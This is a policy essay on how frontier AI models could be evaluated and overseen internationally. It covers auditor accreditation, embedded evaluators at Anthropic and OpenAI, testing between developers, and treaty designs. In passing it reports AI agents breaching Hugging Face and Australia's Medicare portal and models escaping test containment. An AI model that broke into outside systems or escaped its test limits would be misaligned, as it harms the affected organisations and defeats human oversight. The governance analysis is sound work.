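Mutual recognition mainly helps governments that can afford a testing institute. An independent evaluator, which is neither a developer nor a government, could examine a model or a company once and give its findings to every government that wanted them. METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, has already done something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Any government can read the results, but the companies took part voluntarily and could refuse next time.

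### How a shared system could run

A government that relies on a private report first needs to know that the evaluator is competent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm that is good at tests of hacking would not automatically qualify to run tests in biology. It also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from a government. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

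Other countries might not trust an accreditor that answers to the US government. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had this problem in China, where the authorities kept it from fully inspecting local audit firms until 2022. For AI, several governments could share the work of inspecting evaluators while each keeps its own list of the ones it accepts. This would be easier to start than a single world accreditor because no government would have to give up the final say.

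Paying evaluators without compromising their independence is a harder problem. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, a harsh report that raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points costs the evaluator an expected $3 million. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, sign standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between evaluators and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One option is a levy that developers would pay into a common fund, with the accreditor assigning the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but couldn't drop one for being too critical.

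The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. Measuring how well a model hacks may require only the model with its safeguards off, but checking whether the developer would notice a model misbehaving inside the company requires logs, monitoring records and conversations with staff.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. A government would want to know what the model can do without safeguards. A hospital that uses the model would want to know whether the findings still apply to its version, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold.

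Insurers could use the same report to set prices. An insurer that puts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim at 2% needs a premium of at least $10 million to cover expected claims. If an audit convinces it that good monitoring halves that chance, the minimum falls to $5 million, and a $3 million audit pays for itself. But a premium reflects only the losses that the insurer would have to cover. If victims of an attack in another country would never be compensated, the insurer has no financial reason to consider them, so governments can't leave the choice of tests to the insurance market.

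Someone also has to be liable when a finding is wrong. An evaluator might charge $2 million for an audit and have a 0.5% chance of carelessly missing a fault that leads to a $1 billion loss. If it had to pay for the whole loss, its expected bill would be $5 million, and no sensible firm would take the job. With liability capped at $20 million, the expected bill would be $100,000, which the evaluator could insure against. The developer should stay liable for the rest, so that it can't use an audit to shed responsibility. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided the protection leaves no gap in liability. A shared system would also need to settle which country's courts hear a claim from a foreign government that relied on a bad report.

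### A consortium, graded audits and California's bills

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed bringing developers and outside evaluators into one organisation. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, accredit evaluators and delegate the work to them. According to the paper, the existing system had too few kinds of evaluator, put its effort in the wrong places and encouraged races to the bottom. Of the six outside evaluators on the paper's partial list in September 2023, only the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had known partnerships with leading developers.

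The consortium would also simplify communication. Five developers, ten evaluators and twenty governments would need 350 separate relationships if each dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, but 35 if each dealt only with the consortium.

Including developers as members would help because they know what their next models will do and can provide access, but it is risky because they would belong to the organisation that accredits their evaluators. The consortium could bar them from voting on accreditation and on which evaluator gets which job.

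Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to consult the people affected, hold workshops and raise money before setting up the consortium. Three years later, nobody appears to have created it, although parts of it exist separately. The Frontier Model Forum brings developers together, and the AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions evaluators work under.

Brundage and colleagues would instead keep the evaluators as separate organisations and grade their audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and reports mainly on a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company, including its computer security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

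They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The grades would help a foreign government judge how much a report depends on the developer's own claims. For example, "We found no attempt to disable monitoring" is weaker evidence if the company chose which logs the auditor read.

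Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could gain work from it. This is a good reason for someone else to approve the standards, but not a reason to reject the plan, because few other people have the necessary experience.

California's Senate Bill 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. In later discussion, including in Virginia, such bodies have been called independent verification organisations.

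The defence gives developers a strong reason to take part even though the law doesn't require it. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, so the scheme depends on the attorney general removing bad ones. Other countries could use a Californian verifier's findings, but a defence in a Californian court would not protect the developer in a Canadian one. Canada would have to offer its own reward or make the check compulsory.

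A second California proposal, Assembly Bill 1405 of 2025, would have set up a public register where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. A register is much cheaper to run than accreditation and would help a foreign government identify an auditor. But enrolling does not prove that an auditor can test a frontier model, so the government would still have to check that.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

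In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have since brought evaluators in or signed agreements to do so, on very different terms.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

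On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms of five of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
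| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not announced in detail |

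The fourth OpenAI assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

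The OpenAI pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

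Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true account that Apollo can't verify independently out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can tell readers when this happens. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

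For a foreign government, the most serious restriction is the ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was one that OpenAI used internally. If Transluce had found a similar danger in advance, it could not have told Australia. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some influence. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes a member, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. The committee could warn other governments about a finding, but Transluce's published terms do not require it to.

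### Time, publication and conflicts of interest

Evaluators also need enough time to use the access they get. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back, bringing the total to six days. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, though they said the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

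METR's longer stay at Anthropic should help, but the team is small. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's invitation.

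The evidence is mixed on whether evaluators can publish freely. METR disclosed that its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Yet evaluators have published serious criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, it said the report's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk.

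Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. In its February to March report, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Every shared report should include such a statement, because a foreign government cannot otherwise tell whether the redacted text contains a password or describes a major danger.

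How companies treat their staff also affects the evidence evaluators can gather. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, even those with approved staff. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help if employees believed they were private.

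Conflicts of interest are easier to identify from documents. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by having no shares in it and no funding from it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant commercial business.

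A government should give more weight to METR's findings than to Accenture's when the two have similar access, though Accenture's AI specialists may still do careful work and Reuters reports that their partnership with Anthropic is at an early stage. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce still has an interest in being invited back.

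### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which showed each company things its usual tests might have missed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors.

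OpenAI and Anthropic may later reach a bigger agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding deal in September. Each would test the other's commercial models through an API and would not keep the data. The deal was not final at that point, and its terms could still change.

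Rival developers have the skill and computing power that small evaluators lack. They also have a reason to look hard for faults, although they might exaggerate them, or go easy on each other if both are about to launch a model. An outside referee could set the tests in advance and publish all the results. But the pilot and the reported deal both cover models that customers can already use, so they don't replace pre-release tests. A rival would be one of the last organisations to get an unreleased model, because testing it would reveal what the developer was about to sell.

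Competition law may also discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that even the possibility of an antitrust case could deter American developers from working together on safety. Testing a rival's public model raises fewer antitrust problems than acting jointly on the results. If companies agreed to delay a dangerous model, for example, a regulator could see this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Felstead recommends legal protection for safety work and clearer official guidance. In an international scheme, companies would need both from every major market where they compete.

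The five designs differ in who vouches for the evaluator and who picks it.

| Design | Who vouches for the evaluator | Who picks it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (2023) | The consortium | The consortium | Parts exist separately |
| Graded audits (2026) | An accreditor, with government-approved standards | The developer, with limits on shopping around | AAL-1 matches the best current practice |
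| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | The attorney general | The developer | A proposed model for other laws |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer | METR inside Anthropic; four agreements at OpenAI |
| Testing between developers | Nobody | The two developers | One pilot; a second deal under negotiation in September 2026 |

In the arrangements that developers have actually carried out, they chose their own examiners. The proposals with an outside accreditor remain largely on paper.

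### When developers share a contractor

A shared evaluator can save money and make results easier to compare, but it can also repeat the same mistake with several clients. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests involving the same contractor, Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Irregular was already one of a small group of regular testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said the outside laboratories it worked with were METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which has since been renamed Irregular.

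Two incidents with one contractor could have a common cause or separate ones. Either way, replacing that contractor would not have solved the whole problem, because models also escaped from other organisations' tests that year, including UK AISI's. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models going beyond the intended limits of a test. It attributed these cases to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities.

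When developers share a contractor, the average number of incidents stays the same, but the incidents happen together. Suppose four developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 5% chance of making a serious configuration mistake. The chance that at least one developer has an incident is about 19%, and the chance that all four do is less than one in 100,000. If all four instead use one contractor with the same 5% chance of a mistake, and it repeats any mistake at every developer, both chances are 5%.

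An evaluator that uses the same test setup for several developers can fix a containment flaw for all of them at once, if it tells every client. Its contracts should therefore require it to report a containment failure to all the developers it works for, and to the accreditor, within a day or so. Otherwise, confidentiality clauses would give it a reason to warn only the client whose model escaped. Once informed, the accreditor could suspend the faulty type of test everywhere while other evaluators continued with different types.

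Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic, whose models had also reached outside systems during security tests, paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after strengthening its test systems and setting new requirements for outside organizations that run high-risk tests. But if each developer writes its own requirements, a contractor with four clients may have to follow four sets of safety rules. Common rules would be easier to follow and inspect, and the accreditor is the obvious body to write them.

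### Private evaluators, public institutes and mixtures of the two

Private evaluators can often start quickly because they need only a contract. They can also specialise and pay salaries that a civil service may not be able to match. A non-profit may also be more acceptable abroad than a foreign government's institute, because it is not part of a state with an army or intelligence service to support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one METR assessment, and its findings did not have to pass through a government that might want to protect the companies.

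But a private evaluator has to obey the law where it works. Under the US order of June 2026, for example, an American evaluator's foreign staff would have had to stop work on two Anthropic models. Governments in China or Russia might also see little difference between an American non-profit and an American agency.

Public institutes can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks to write test questions. Some public bodies can also compel a company to cooperate. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state can use the lawsuit to seek documents that OpenAI would never show an evaluator it had invited. A private evaluator answers mainly to its board and funders, but elected politicians can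 question a public institute about its mistakes, as British members of parliament did when UK AISI lost early access to a model.

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) chose Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the institute and the company planned to write tests together, which Scale would run. Developers could test a model once and share the results with the international network of institutes, so governments would not all have to build their own testing centres.

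The plan had two weaknesses. Developers could choose whether to share their results, so favorable ones were more likely to be shared. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, which was supposed to test Meta's competitors. An accreditor would have needed the power to suspend Scale from this testing as soon as the sale was agreed, even if its tests were excellent.

A better division of work would have private evaluators spend months inside a company checking its monitoring, security and decisions, while public institutes test models with secret questions. Governments could require developers by law to admit an accredited evaluator, as Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028. The developer then could not withdraw the evaluator's access after a bad report, and the government would not have to hire every specialist itself.

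### Countries with no evaluator of their own

Most countries have neither a well-equipped institute nor a private evaluator that works for them. They can read public reports from METR, Apollo and Transluce, but they can't choose the questions or see what the developer removed. An evaluator in San Francisco may also overlook a danger that matters mainly elsewhere, such as safeguards that fail in Kiswahili.

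These countries could fund an evaluator together. If 30 of them each contributed $500,000 a year, its budget would be $15 million, about the same as CAISI's published budget. The evaluator could add tasks in their languages, explain its reports to their officials and warn them all about an urgent danger on the same day. A rotating group of members could choose its projects, so that the largest contributor did not always decide.

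This evaluator's members would need more than money to get it into OpenAI or Anthropic. Their purchasing could give them leverage, since many of them buy AI services for hospitals, schools and ministries. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A developer might stop selling to one small country that did this, but 30 countries with the same rule would be a market worth keeping. These countries could still demand reports only on the products they buy. For models that a developer uses only internally, they would depend on a government with power over the company.

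## Agreements between governments, including rivals

A developer's home government can legally require the company to let evaluators in and to test models before using them internally. Other governments can press for such laws by offering to pass the same laws themselves or by penalizing refusal. In autumn 2026, two groups of leaders signed joint texts on frontier models, and the United States and China held separate talks about warning each other when an AI system goes wrong.

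### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries the next day, possibly counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

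The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. His office published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Early counts of its signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. The list on Government.nl has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the company Sakana AI.

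| Signed | Countries and institutions | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | None |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; the European Commission | None |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
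| Neither text | The United States, China, India | Google, Meta |

The United States and China have the most power over frontier developers, so their absence from the signatories matters most. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. Three of the largest American developers did, so the other signatories have a commitment to hold them to, even without the US government's support.

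The two texts address similar topics, but the Call is firmer about testing and the Paris Declaration is more detailed about what developers should do.

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should include mandatory testing in their safety protocols | No separate promise; safety standards apply "across the model lifecycle" |
| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators should get sufficient access | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
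| Common methods | Governments should coordinate standards | Signatories will set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Publishing results | No promise about test results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Internal use | No specific promise | Developers will be able to shut down models during training and internal use |
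| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | None |

Neither text sets a date, a budget or a sanction. The leaders who signed the Call demanded mandatory testing from companies but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. A company that imposes a test on itself can drop it later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, does not make testing compulsory worldwide and sets no capability thresholds.

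The Paris promise on independent evaluation has a second qualification, that it should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could therefore argue that it already keeps this promise through its agreements with embedded evaluators, even though one of them, Transluce, can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The repository is more promising because governments could use it to compare tests. But if developers decide which findings are sensitive, they could leave out the worst results, so each entry should at least list the tests whose results are withheld. The declaration also refers to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A country without its own standards could use this wording to adopt a partner's, as it might under a mutual recognition agreement.

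Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, does not object to the content of the AI safety declaration that Canada joined. But he says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that it will not work without regulators to follow it up.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to seeking a worldwide agreement. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks it would take years to negotiate, while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would probably be faster, and it doesn't need China's consent. But a prosecution comes after the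 harm, and the EU has the least power over models never offered in Europe. Enforcing existing law would give developers a reason to test carefully, but it would not give foreign institutes access to their models.

### Certifying countries

Neither text has an enforcement mechanism, so a stronger agreement would need one from elsewhere. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator properly oversees the developers on its territory.

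The organisation's auditors might ask whether the law requires pre-release tests, whether the national institute has the staff and access to run them, and what the regulator did after the last bad result. They would not need the model or the secret test questions, which makes this design easier to accept than one that sends foreign inspectors into companies.

A country that refused or failed the audit would not get a certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import its AI products, including goods made with AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. The design is based on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country with poor oversight.

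But an import ban would be harder to enforce on AI models than on aircraft, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, while a model can be downloaded across a border. A ban would hurt a company with paying customers abroad. It would do much less to a company that gives its model away, and people in certified countries could still use the files.

The ban is also weakest against the largest producers. If a medium-sized country sold certified countries $5 billion of AI services a year, and proper oversight would cost it $100 million a year, it would have a strong reason to seek a certificate. If the uncertified country were the United States, certified countries might be buying $200 billion of services a year that were worth $300 billion to them. A ban would cost them a net $100 billion a year, and some of them would look for an excuse not to impose it.

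The United States could enforce such a scheme better than any other country because it already restricts exports of advanced chips. So far it has used those controls to protect its lead over China, not to reward countries for testing models well.

### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

Støre compared the institution proposed in the Call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors visit sites to check the declarations. The agency can't punish a government that cheats or blocks an inspection, but its board can report the government to the UN Security Council.

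An AI inspectorate could ask governments to declare their large data centres and frontier models. International inspectors would check the declarations and confirm that each model had the required tests, by reading the records or repeating some of the tests. They would report any refusal to the member states. If the inspectorate had to rely on the Security Council to punish refusals, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

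Nuclear material is a helpful comparison for chips but a poor one for models. Inspectors can weigh uranium and work out how much is missing. They can also count chips, which are expensive and fill large buildings. But someone can copy a model's files without anything going missing, and inspectors can't tell from the files what the model can do. They would need both a count of the chips and a good test of the model.

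The nuclear system also puts the lightest duties on the strongest countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open. Under an AI agreement on the same terms, the United States and China would face the least inspection. To avoid this, both would have to accept the same inspections as everyone else, which neither has offered to do.

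A new agency would also be slow to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The institutes that already test models could provide the first inspectors, but those inspectors would still need a treaty to inspect a company without its consent.

### A treaty with capability thresholds

Leaders suggest in the Call that a new institution could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under a treaty based on this idea, governments would decide in advance which abilities worry them and what happens when a model has one. For instance, a developer's home government might have to notify the others if a model completed more than half of a set of simulated attacks. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch, and could not publish the model's parameters.

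The home government would do most of the checking, and the other members would need a right to see the test or repeat it. If a government refused, the others could cut off its supply of chips or suspend their own limits. Suspending limits would be easy, but it would leave everyone with the unrestrained competition the treaty was supposed to prevent. A treaty would need smaller penalties that members could apply first.

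Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, before it is safe. Limits on training have the advantage of applying before a dangerous model exists, but governments that accepted them would give up much larger benefits than they would by delaying one release for a test.

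Arms control treaties often limit missiles or bombers, which other countries can count, but nobody can count a model's abilities from outside. Even its developer may be surprised by them. At a forum in Hong Kong, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

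A government that wants to avoid the treaty's duties can also test less well. Even an honest tester will sometimes miss that a model has crossed the threshold. If a model's true success rate is 55% and the threshold is 50%, a test of 40 runs will fail to show a rate above 50% about a third of the time.

One answer is to require approval for every model instead of waiting for a bad result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a rule that would bar developers from deploying a system, even internally, until it was on an approved list. Passing a standard set of evaluations could be one condition for approval. Such a rule would have covered the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But a weak evaluation would still let a dangerous model through, and other countries would need a way to detect systems that nobody had submitted.

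Certification is the least demanding of the three designs for a government worried about its secrets, so it is the easiest place to start. An inspectorate or a threshold treaty could achieve more, but only if the United States and China wanted it to.

### What the United States wants

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

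Trump rejects an outside body with authority over American developers, but he does not oppose all testing. His administration tests models through CAISI, and he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. Some of the reasons for rejecting such a body are serious. A worldwide regulator could be slow, and a rival government could use it to learn what American companies are building or to hold them back.

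Bessent has also argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A better model can help defenders find flaws first, but it helps less when the attacker is an American company's own agent, as it was at Hugging Face and in Australia.

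The administration does join international agreements about AI when they protect its technology. On 15 November, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and computer networks (VOA, 2026). India is therefore willing to join some international statements on AI, although it stayed out of the Call and the Paris Declaration.

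OpenAI has called for global technical standards under American leadership. Standards would specify how to measure a danger and leave each government to decide how to respond to the results, so Trump could support them without accepting a worldwide regulator. American officials already strongly influence testing methods through the international network of AI institutes.

Other countries might not trust standards that the United States controls. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua University scholar, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that judgements about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos rely mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. She adds that outsiders can't easily tell who did the assessment. Other countries would find American leadership easier to accept if they could propose tests, vote on the rules and reproduce the results.

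Some Americans want their government to go much further. IFP, a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither the letter nor Ansari's call has changed the administration's position.

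### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting he planned to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, use UK AISI's expertise and promote international standards.

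The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, because the United States, China and India are all members. Eight of its 19 member countries have signed at least one of the two autumn texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. An agreement that every member could accept might be even weaker than the Paris Declaration.

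Burnham also has little to bargain with. Britain depends on American consent for early access to most frontier models, and it lost some of that access for a time in September. It did not sign the Call, and British law doesn't require testing before release. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should accept a duty that Britain has not imposed at home.

A narrow proposal would have a better chance. Each G20 member could name an office that receives warnings about AI incidents at any hour, and members with institutes could use one format for test reports. Neither step would make the United States accept foreign regulation. The proposal would also be consistent with what Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting, that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain could then ask for the promise it needs most, that any government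 that stops its developers from sharing models with other members' institutes will give a reason.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the United States had not made a parallel statement. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a system in September for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their Washington summit later that month (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

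Before Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also work out how to share methods for testing advanced AI systems. The leaders met for an hour on 19 November.

| Subject | Outcome | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Agreed in September | Not operating before Shenzhen; unclear since |
| Sharing test methods | An American aim for Shenzhen | No announced result |
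| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in any written statement |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to one financial news site | Unconfirmed |

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not explain what they are.

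None of this commits either country to testing a civilian model before release. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen on AI risks. Trump and Xi could return to the subject in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

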